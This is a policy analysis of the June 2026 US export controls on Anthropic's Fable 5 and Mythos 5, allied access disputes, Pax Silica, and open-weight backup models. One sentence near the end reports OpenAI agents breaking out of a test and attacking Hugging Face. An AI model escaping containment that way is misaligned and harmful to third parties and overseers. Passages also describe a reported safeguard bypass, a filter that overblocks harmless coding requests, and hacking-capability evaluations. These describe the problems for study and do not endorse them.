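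These were Anthropic's own tests, but the company had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the Amazon report, thought the government's response was far out of proportion. More than a hundred cyber and technology executives asked the administration to lift the ban, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that the ban had taken the best models away from defenders.

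Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass itself, because it named the models it had compared and the government published no technical evidence. The government's broader fear is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic acknowledged that someone would probably eventually find a universal bypass, one that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of hacking tasks.

Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that kept testing of frontier models voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing. CEPA, a Washington think tank, objected that the government had disabled a model within 24 hours of a corporate complaint, even though it had reviewed the model before release.

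### The Pentagon dispute

Some critics suspected retaliation because the government and Anthropic were already in court over military contracts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", while Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they failed to agree, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk.

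A federal judge struck down that designation in August 2026, finding that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the judge called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim". The ruling concerned the Pentagon measures and did not decide why Lutnick acted in June.

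Sacks denied any connection between the two disputes, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded to the June directive by celebrating his department's earlier break with Anthropic. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, thinks that an observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, but that the lack of a trusted review process would be a problem even without that animosity.

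### Mythos returns to some, then Fable to everyone

Anthropic's technical staff spent the next two weeks in talks with officials. The controls were still in force when Trump and Amodei attended the same session of the G7 summit in France on 17 June.

On 26 June Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic described those who regained access as "US organizations". A British engineer could therefore use Mythos again at an approved American bank, but not at a British one. The controls on Fable stayed in place for everyone.

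Lutnick reserved the right to change the scope of the licence requirement if circumstances changed, and to alter the list of approved organisations "at any time". He could therefore withdraw permission even from a trusted partner on the list.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that checks requests and answers. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often, so allied programmers found Fable slightly more restrictive than before the shutdown.

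Lutnick announced that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's own list of commitments was more specific:

- give designated US government partners early access to test major new models and their safeguards
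- quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and patterns of misuse
- assign staff and computing power to joint research with the government
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the industry

Anthropic made these commitments to Washington, and they gave allied governments no right to take part in the tests, see the results or be warned of another withdrawal.

The new filter fixed that bypass but did not remove the broader danger. Anthropic still thought it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant. The government may have strengthened its own systems in the meantime, as the official had suggested it would, or industry pressure may have changed its mind. It published no standard explaining why 18 days was long enough.

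After lifting the controls, the department could still send another letter, and it kept a less formal say over Mythos. On 30 June, with the licence requirement gone, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for Glasswing's international partners. A one-line update on 1 July announced that access to both models had returned but did not mention those partners. The EU got access to Mythos later. In October, Anthropic moved Glasswing members into a wider programme with three levels of access for security professionals.

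### Is it an export when a foreigner asks a question?

The directive raised the question of whether American law allows the government to treat it as an export when someone abroad, such as a nurse in Oslo, sends a question to Fable on an American server. No court has answered this, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first restricts supplies for military intelligence in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He applied it to every foreign person, and his letter did not explain which military intelligence uses Fable or Mythos made possible. The second, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used that power.

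Both provisions still require an export. The Harvard analysis focuses on what counts as a release, the act that triggers the deemed-export rule. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release because it does not reveal how the technology works. Fable's users likewise never see its weights, design or source code. The bureau also treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

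The government's best reply is that, with enough access, someone could transfer much of a model's ability through distillation, without copying its weights. Distillation means asking a model a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which Anthropic itself had accused Chinese developers of doing. But the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though people can work backwards from it to something like the source code. The Harvard analysis therefore questions whether the possibility of distillation can turn ordinary use into a release.

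Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that an answer that helps someone build a cyber weapon might itself be controlled technology. The user certainly receives the answer, so this theory could justify controlling dangerous answers. But Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole, including harmless uses such as helping a user in Oslo with a spreadsheet.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought current law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt. On 18 June four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They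 also asked whether he had skipped a consultation process that the 2018 act requires.

The Harvard analysis concludes that the directive's legal backing was novel and uncertain. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the directive was on "very shaky legal ground". These doubts are serious, but they do not establish that the directive was unlawful.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes software for lawyers and employs Canadians, sought such a finding. It sued the US government in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). It argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable, on which it had built its platform, and that the government had exceeded its powers under export control and emergency economic law. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)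 summarises the complaint.

Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. The judge therefore never ruled on the directive. The Commerce Department can use the same theory again, and a future challenger would have to start from the beginning. That case might also end without a ruling if the suspension ended within weeks.

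### What allied users lost

Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable before the shutdown. Nolan's report of his remarks does not name a hospital or describe any harm to patients. Fable had been available for only four days, so hospitals had little time to become dependent on it.

Users could also switch to other models, since Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed online. For many people, the loss was the difference between Fable and the next-best model, plus the work of switching, which could be substantial for a bank or hospital. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check their customer commitments, data-handling rules and testing requirements before sending work to a different model. Companies whose software automatically adopted the newest model were especially exposed.

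Cyber defenders had more to lose. Anthropic described Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June included operators of power, water and healthcare systems outside the United States, but it is unclear how many of them had passed Anthropic's security checks and started using the model by 12 June. It is also unclear whether partners could return to Mythos Preview, the April version, which Anthropic did not list among the suspended models.

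ENISA may have lost only the prospect of access to Mythos 5. German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes an agreement in early June to give the agency the model, but on 1 June ENISA's spokesperson had said the conditions were still under discussion. Axios reported that the withdrawal had "stunted" allies' cyber capabilities, but it did not identify an attack that succeeded or a flaw that went unrepaired as a result. Such losses would be hard to detect, because defenders cannot know which flaws the model would have found.

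The political reaction is much better documented. Carney said on 14 June that it was "never a good idea to have one option". Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, said AI infrastructure was as essential as electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it.

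## June to December 2026: what allies asked of Washington and what they got

The June directive cut foreigners off from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for up to 18 days. Allied governments asked the United States to stop treating them worse than Americans and to promise not to cut them off again. They got Fable back, and later some access to Mythos, but not the promise. Meanwhile, the US government gained a larger say in who receives new American models first.

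| When | What an ally asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May | Access to Mythos for EU institutions | The EU's cyber agency had Mythos 5 by September |
| 14 June | Export controls that do not discriminate | Washington lifted the controls on 30 June |
| 15 to 17 June | An exemption for "trusted partners" | Talks at the G7, but no published scheme |
| June | Entry to Pax Silica without copying American chip controls | An informal assurance |
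| Late June | Guaranteed access to American chips and models | No guarantee |

### Equal treatment and the trusted-partner idea

Within two days, the European Commission complained that the export controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). This objection left Washington free to restrict a dangerous model as long as it did not sort users by nationality. A ban on everyone would have met the Commission's demand without giving Europeans access. In practice, Europeans and Americans were both cut off for most of the shutdown, because Anthropic had switched the models off for Americans too. The difference in treatment began to affect access on 26 June, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let approved American organisations return to Mythos 5.

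The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Around the opening dinner, several delegates discussed an exemption with American officials, mainly Lutnick. The exemption would let a limited number of "trusted partners" use American frontier models despite the ban on foreigners, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). The partners could be countries or companies.

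Whether Washington approved whole countries or individual companies would have mattered a great deal to a country like Italy. If Italy had qualified, its hospitals and small firms could have used Fable, and Washington would have had to rely on the Italian authorities to keep Chinese intelligence out. If Washington had approved companies one at a time, a large bank in Milan might have qualified while its smaller competitors waited. Lutnick took the company-by-company approach when he partly reopened Mythos, but only for organisations in the United States.

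French President Emmanuel Macron publicly called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but criticised their response as "strictly nationalist" (Associated Press, carried by Newsday, 2026). He said he had urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself, and warned that American AI companies could lose value if they switched off access. As a first step, he wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate. He also promised more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down.

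No European bank had received Mythos when Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, argued that European access was also in America's interest. "We use each other's trusted technology, and our financial systems are interconnected," she told the leaders and AI executives at lunch, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A successful attack on a bank in Frankfurt could spread losses to New York.

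In their joint statement, the leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cyber experts to assess how frontier AI could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, quotes further commitments to "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing AI models, and to more information sharing through a G7 group of cyber experts. These commitments could help a regulator without access to a model if a country with access shares its results, but they did not give any ally the right to use one. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere and attended the lunch, told the Associated Press, "I think the consensus was we need something."

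Macron expected progress on wider access within weeks. On 30 June Washington lifted the controls altogether, so trusted partners no longer needed an exemption. It is hard to know how much the allies contributed to the decision, since American technology companies had been asking for the same thing and Anthropic had made concessions.

### The EU joins Pax Silica

In late June, before the controls ended, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains. Germany and the Netherlands joined the same week. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 member countries at that point, plus the EU and Taiwan. Canada, which attended the December 2025 launch as a guest, had not joined.

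France had objected to the EU joining Pax Silica. Tao (2026), in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*, cites a Euronews report that France saw the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and as contrary to the EU's policy of reducing its dependence on foreign technology. Tao writes for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in Western disagreements, but Reiners (2026) confirms the objection in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the American think tank CEPA. According to Reiners, France gave way after informal guarantees that membership would not require the EU to copy American chip export controls, such as those on ASML's machines.

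This assurance had limited value. The Commission had confirmed that the Pax Silica declaration was not legally binding, so joining could not have forced the EU to adopt any controls. The United States could also still restrict ASML under its own law, as it had in 2023.

Roberto Viola, the EU's most senior digital policy official, travelled to Washington to sign the declaration. Reiners writes that Viola mainly wanted a guarantee of future access to advanced American chips and AI models, and that he returned to Brussels without even an informal one. In Snyder's terms, the EU got some reassurance about entrapment, the risk of being drawn into Washington's contest with China, but none about abandonment.

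Viola's bargaining position was weak. The EU had some leverage because Washington wanted European help in reducing its reliance on Chinese critical minerals. But the EU signed without getting what it had asked for, and its signature on a non-binding text was little to offer in exchange for a lasting commitment.

A useful guarantee would also have been difficult to write. Washington would probably have demanded a national security exception, much as the 1958 nuclear treaty with Britain let each government refuse transfers it considered too risky. Lutnick justified the June directive on national security grounds, so a guarantee with that exception would not have prevented the shutdown. Allies might have gained more from a narrower promise, either to warn them in advance or to treat their organisations like American ones whenever access resumed. Under the second promise, approved British and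 German organisations could have returned to Mythos on 26 June.

Reiners thinks Washington wants allies to be loyal to American technology but also wants to keep the right to use their dependence against them. He argues that Washington should guarantee access because the fear of a cutoff is pushing European buyers towards other suppliers. The Trump administration had relaxed chip controls on China for a similar reason, as it worried about losing customers to Huawei.

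The United States also wanted allies to regulate AI less. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that 35 countries at the same Pax Silica summit signed a separate declaration favouring growth over strict AI rules. A few days later, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that EU legislation was "not up for negotiation". An EU delegation was then in the United States to arrange a regular technology dialogue, which both sides expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the two sides had yet to settle how often officials would meet and how senior they would be.

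### Ankara and the wait for Mythos

NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after Fable returned. In a preview of the meeting, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) described allies as frustrated that Washington still decided who could use the models with the strongest hacking abilities. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, had told Politico that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that the alliance had to adapt. She argued that allies could use any capability available to their adversaries if they moved first; an ally without access to Mythos, however, could not do so with that model.

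Stanciuc expected allies to press for access in private conversations because the official programme would hardly mention the subject. If they did, the EU got no lasting commitment as a result. Three months later, Reiners found that Europeans still had no guarantee of access.

Britain had been one of the few countries that could evaluate Mythos at the beginning, and its AI Security Institute later helped test Fable's safeguards. The institute's expertise probably helped Britain get this access, since it could give Anthropic useful results in return. But the access was for testing and did not extend to British hospitals or banks.

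South Korea's SK Telecom reportedly lost access to Mythos at Washington's request. South Korea was a founding signatory of Pax Silica, but that gave the company no published way to contest the decision.

Although Japan was also a founder and Canada never joined, the June directive treated their citizens identically, and users in both countries could return to Fable on the same day. It is unclear whether Japanese or Canadian organisations were using Mythos, because Anthropic did not name the countries in its June expansion.

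The EU waited longest for a model it had openly requested. Anthropic had made an offer to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, before the directive, but on 1 July Regnier said only that the Commission looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with the company. In the meantime, the Commission had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gave the EU a second supplier, though one also under US authority.

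Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on 10 September that ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5, about three months after the first selected partners. This request had the clearest result of any the allies made. ENISA could now study the model's capabilities itself and use its findings to advise European governments. But the banks, hospitals and power companies it advises did not gain access as a result, and the first partners had already had three months to look for flaws in their own software.

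### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June, ten days before the directive. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Officials measure this ability with classified tests.

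The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework for the developers of these models. A developer that takes part can give the US government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company receives the model. The developer and the government also choose "trusted partners" together, which then get the model before general release to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order sets no date for general release.

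If a developer planned to give its partners a model on 1 October, for example, the government could start testing it at the beginning of September. A Danish electricity company would receive the model in October at the earliest, and only if the developer and Washington had selected the company.

The order does not mention allies. It directs federal agencies to help American operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order does not exclude the Danish company from becoming a trusted partner, but it gives the company no way to apply and no right to a decision.

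Under one clause, the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or advance approval for releasing a model. Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence for Fable and Mythos. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, calls this a "stark contradiction".

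Lutnick's use of export control law contradicted the impression the order had given, but the order's clause on licensing limits only the powers created by its own section. Another clause preserves the authority that other laws give government departments. An ally that had read the order in early June as a promise not to require licenses for AI models would therefore have been mistaken.

Just Security, an online law journal, argued that the administration could not create a mandatory permit system without authority from Congress, and that the courts would immediately block an attempt. No court ruled on the June directive before Washington lifted it.

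The voluntary design also has weaknesses for the government. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that a major developer could decline to take part, or that the review might be too short to find a serious danger. The threat of another export control makes refusal much less likely.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models publicly on 26 June, but at the US government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" when he announced it. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted these partners, but OpenAI said only that it had told the government who was taking part. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

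A delay of 12 days is easier for users to manage than a shutdown, because no hospital or bank has yet built the new model into its work. But early recipients still get a head start in finding and repairing flaws. The delay kept the model from most Americans too, so the Commission's complaint about discrimination would not have applied. There was also no obvious order to challenge in court, because OpenAI had agreed to a request.

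In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for the lists of partners that received their restricted cyber models, under a programme called Gold Eagle (summarised in Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House maintained that participation was voluntary. Washington had already objected to some of Anthropic's proposed partners in April, so the programme, as reported, made an existing practice wider and more regular.

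In early August, the administration reportedly finished the framework required by the executive order, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know about it, including which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article.

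The last point especially affects Britain, because its AI Security Institute had been testing American models early. If the framework strictly follows the sequence in the executive order, British testers may have to wait for the Americans to finish. If it restricts sharing with foreign governments, British testers may need Washington's consent to test a model at all.

ENISA's access to Mythos 5 suggests that the framework did not ban all such sharing. Euronews reported that access about a month after the administration reportedly completed the framework. But ENISA belongs to the EU rather than a national government, and the model was already three months old. ENISA's access is therefore weak evidence about whether an allied government could receive a new model before release.

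The term "trusted partner" adds to the confusion, because officials use it in different ways:

- At the G7, diplomats used it for countries or companies that would be exempt from an export ban.
- In Executive Order 14409, it refers to recipients that a developer and the US government choose for early access to a model.
- In the Pax Silica declaration, it has no definition.

A German bank could be based in a Pax Silica country and still have no claim to early access to OpenAI's next model. The Center for American Progress warns that, without public rules, the administration could choose trusted partners in secret and favour its political friends. It has no evidence that this has happened, and it accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even without favouritism, the lack of rules means honest applicants cannot know what security standard to meet or why they failed.

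Some partners asked to help design the controls. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". The executive order provides for the US government to cooperate with developers, but not with other governments.

The formal export controls on Fable and Mythos ended on 30 June, but by October the American government's informal influence over releases had grown from disputes about Anthropic's partners to a role in the launches of both leading companies. Reiners wrote that month that American controls on frontier models had "only tightened" since the G7 summit, which is a fair description of the informal influence but wrong about the formal controls.

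### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November the United States and nine partners signed a further Pax Silica agreement, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Some reports counted nine governments in total. One of them, InternetUA's *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times story, leaves out Singapore.

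The signatories of the San Francisco Declaration agreed on a common way to identify the sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure they should protect, according to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which is based on a State Department release. Sensitive technologies include software, components and know-how that could give a hostile country a military or economic advantage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks, communications and digital platforms. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own protections and proposes five working groups, including one on supply chains and another on security.

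It does not name China, but Jiji Press' *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026) describes it as a message to Beijing before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen later that week. China's foreign ministry objected to "closed and exclusive" AI groupings.

The declaration moves the signatories closer to the cooperation Washington has wanted since 2022, in which allies help keep advanced technology from China. It offers them less in return, because the United States did not promise to keep supplying chips or models, although the signatories recognised the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". The signatories also have no common control list like the one CoCom had during the Cold War.

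Four days after Singapore signed, the Commerce Department issued the regulation that requires a licence for advanced chips going there. The risk of diversion may be real, but joining the inner group did not get Singapore the treatment that most European countries received without signing.

European governments were more hesitant. Three days before the signing, Euronews published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). According to 凤凰网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Financial Times, some EU members feared that the terms were too broad and could limit Europe's freedom to set its own technology rules. They had some reason for concern, since the EU already regulates many of the digital platforms and energy networks that the declaration would treat as shared security interests. American officials nevertheless expected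 Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the Commission to sign soon after. It is unclear whether they have.

Little money has followed these declarations. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and chip supply chains. In August it invited bids for a system to check cargo, starting in Panama, with an award of up to $50 million. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of the fund Congress had approved or the department had spent, or whether anyone had won the cargo contract. Neither the fund nor the cargo system would help an ally that lost access to an American model.

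### What an ally can count on in December 2026

By early December the United States had not publicly guaranteed any ally access to its frontier models. A German bank, for example, can subscribe to a publicly released American model without anyone needing an export licence, but the Commerce Department could change that with another letter to the developer. It has not publicly committed to warning the German government first.

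If the bank wants a restricted cyber model, or a new model before its general release, it may also need the US government's approval, and the criteria for approval are not public. A German data centre can still buy advanced American chips without a licence in most cases, although Washington could change that too.

A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs at Cohere, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica and work with American suppliers where possible, and to "build around what we can't". Cohere sells AI to governments that want an alternative to the American companies, so it benefits if he is right.

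## June to December 2026: second suppliers and open-weight models as quick substitutes

Even without a promise from Washington, a company or hospital abroad can prepare within weeks for the next cutoff by signing up with a second AI supplier and keeping an open-weight model on machines it controls. Several large European companies were already doing some of this when the June directive arrived. However, the strongest open-weight models come from China.

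### Setting up a standby

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend using at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus one open-weight model in a domestic data centre. They also suggest asking suppliers for advance notice and help with the transition, although a supplier with 90 minutes to obey an order can offer little notice or help.

A second supplier helps only if the order that cuts off the first does not also cut off the second. Many businesses reach Anthropic's models through a large cloud platform, and in June they lost Fable at the same time as Anthropic's direct customers, because the order bound Anthropic wherever its models ran. Buying the same model from two clouds would not have helped. A contract with OpenAI would have helped, since its models stayed online, but it would not protect against a single order covering both companies.

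The software also has to allow a change of model. Programmers can put a small program, often called a gateway, between the company's applications and the models. Applications send requests to the gateway in one format, and the gateway passes them to whichever model the company has chosen. Many suppliers already accept requests in OpenAI's format. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) used a general command for services that accept this format to reach that Chinese model on the day it came out.

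Woodward and Rogoyski advise storing the open-weight model's weights locally, because a download site can close just as a hosted service can. The company then needs enough computing power to run the model. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 AI chips for it, which is beyond most hospitals. Smaller models need far less. Brand and Lambert (2026) report in *Latest open artifacts (#25)* that a powerful laptop can run Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super.

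An organisation without its own servers can rent them, but it should do so before a crisis. Krywko reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026) that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. A company that looked for a host only after a cutoff would be competing for capacity with every other customer who had lost access.

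### What happens when the first model disappears

Suppose a Danish insurer uses a hosted American model to read claims, flag suspicious ones and draft replies. One morning the model stops answering. A well-prepared insurer would carry out the failover, the switch to its standby, roughly as follows:

1. Find the cause. A technical fault usually ends within hours, while nobody can predict when a government will lift an order.
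2. Send the work to the second supplier. With a gateway, an engineer can do this in minutes.
3. Start the open-weight model if the second supplier is also unavailable, or if the insurer is not allowed to send it medical records.
4. Run old claims with known outcomes through the standby and check its mistakes.
5. Decide which tasks it may do. It might draft letters from the first day while employees take over the fraud checks.
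6. Test the original model again before switching back, because it may have changed, as Fable had when it returned with a stricter filter.

The standby will probably make more mistakes on hard claims. It will also lack some tools that suppliers of hosted models often add, such as web search, document storage and a secure place to run code. An open-weight model comes as a set of files, so the insurer has to provide these tools itself.

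It may also need more computing power than expected. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that on the testing firm's standard tests, the model produced 150 million tokens, the small units of text that models read and write, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. Servers that could handle the insurer's claims with a model that writes less might fall behind with this one.

Employees also lose some of their skill when the model changes. They have learned how to phrase requests to the old model and which of its answers to distrust, but the new model makes different mistakes. Chris Newton-Smith, who runs the company IO, said in SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders* that businesses had rarely stress-tested their dependence on AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend regular failover tests for security-critical work. Sending the standby model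 a small share of ordinary work every day would also reveal problems early and let employees get used to using it.

### What Siemens, Renault and Orange said

VivaTech, a large technology fair in Paris, opened five days after the June directive. For a Reuters report of 22 June, *Analysis-US curbs on AI spur European firms to spread the risk*, Marchandon asked executives there how they were responding. Siemens, Renault, Orange and the French data company ChapsVision said they already used a mix of American, Chinese and European models.

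| Company | Models or suppliers it named | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens | DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Nvidia's Nemotron and others | Companies need flexibility, not self-sufficiency |
| Renault | Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek, Dataiku | It was not yet using DeepSeek in a meaningful way |
| Orange | Able to run any open-source model on its own infrastructure | Europe needs AI that nobody can switch off "on a whim" |
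| ChapsVision | Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI, Qwen | A credible alternative must be ready if a key service stops |

These companies had therefore begun to diversify before the shutdown. Marchandon reports that the restrictions were pushing large companies to diversify faster. This is plausible, but no company in his report said how much it was spending or whether it had tested a switch. Renault's answer shows why a list of suppliers is weak evidence that a company has a working backup.

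Cost was another motive. Suppliers charge by the token, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, use far more tokens than a person asking questions. Orange predicted that executives would be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year, and cited Uber, which had used up its 2026 token budget in four months. Renault said rising token costs were forcing it to adapt. A company that moves routine work to a cheaper open-weight model gains some protection against a cutoff even if it only wanted to save money, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether protection was a motive.

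European suppliers often depend on the United States. Mukherjee and Marchandon reported during the same week that European AI companies still relied on American cloud services, chips and models. An Italian bank could buy software from a European company and find during the next cutoff that the software had been sending the bank's questions to Claude.

### Public bodies moved more slowly

At VivaTech, the French and German governments presented sovereignty as the answer to the suspension (Davies, 2026, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*). The most concrete step came on the eve of the fair, when Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced that France's domestic intelligence agency would replace the American company Palantir with ChapsVision (*Sovereignty fears to dog AI enthusiasm at France's Vivatech*, 2026).

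The announcement came within a week of the directive, but the decision was probably under way beforehand, because an intelligence agency does not choose new data software in a few days. The new software replaces only one layer of the AI stack. ChapsVision uses American and Chinese models, among others, and it is not public which ones the agency's version will use.

The US government follows similar advice itself. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 that tells American national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of how their systems operate. A week later, the Commerce Department gave allies a reason to consider doing the same.

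### The British and American test of Kimi K3

Octave Klaba, who runs the French cloud company OVHcloud, told Marchandon in June that European open models were "not impressive" and that only Chinese ones were left now that American developers had moved to closed models. He was exaggerating, since Nvidia still released open models, but the leading open models were Chinese.

CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June. It was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most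 of 2025, that gap had been six to ten months.

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, and UK AISI and CAISI tested it together before the company released the weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests.

The first, ExploitBench, tested whether a model could turn 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites, into working attacks, with credit for intermediate steps. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. But Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable American models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

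In the second test, the model had to break through a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 made ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens, and reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 averaged step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once, while the two most reliable closed models did so six and seven times out of ten.

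The institutes called these results preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, they could run only some of their usual tests, and Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so the scores overstate the help a paying customer would have received from those models. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

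Both tests measured attack skills, while a hospital or power company wants a standby model for defence. The skills overlap, because a defender who can show that a flaw is exploitable knows to repair it first. A security team that lost access to Mythos and switched to Kimi K3 would therefore have lost a lot of capability on the hardest work, but less on everyday tasks such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which updates to install first. Woodward and Rogoyski say these everyday tasks do not need a frontier model.

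Open-weight models have also been used for defence in one real case. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face fought off the attack with open-weight models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4

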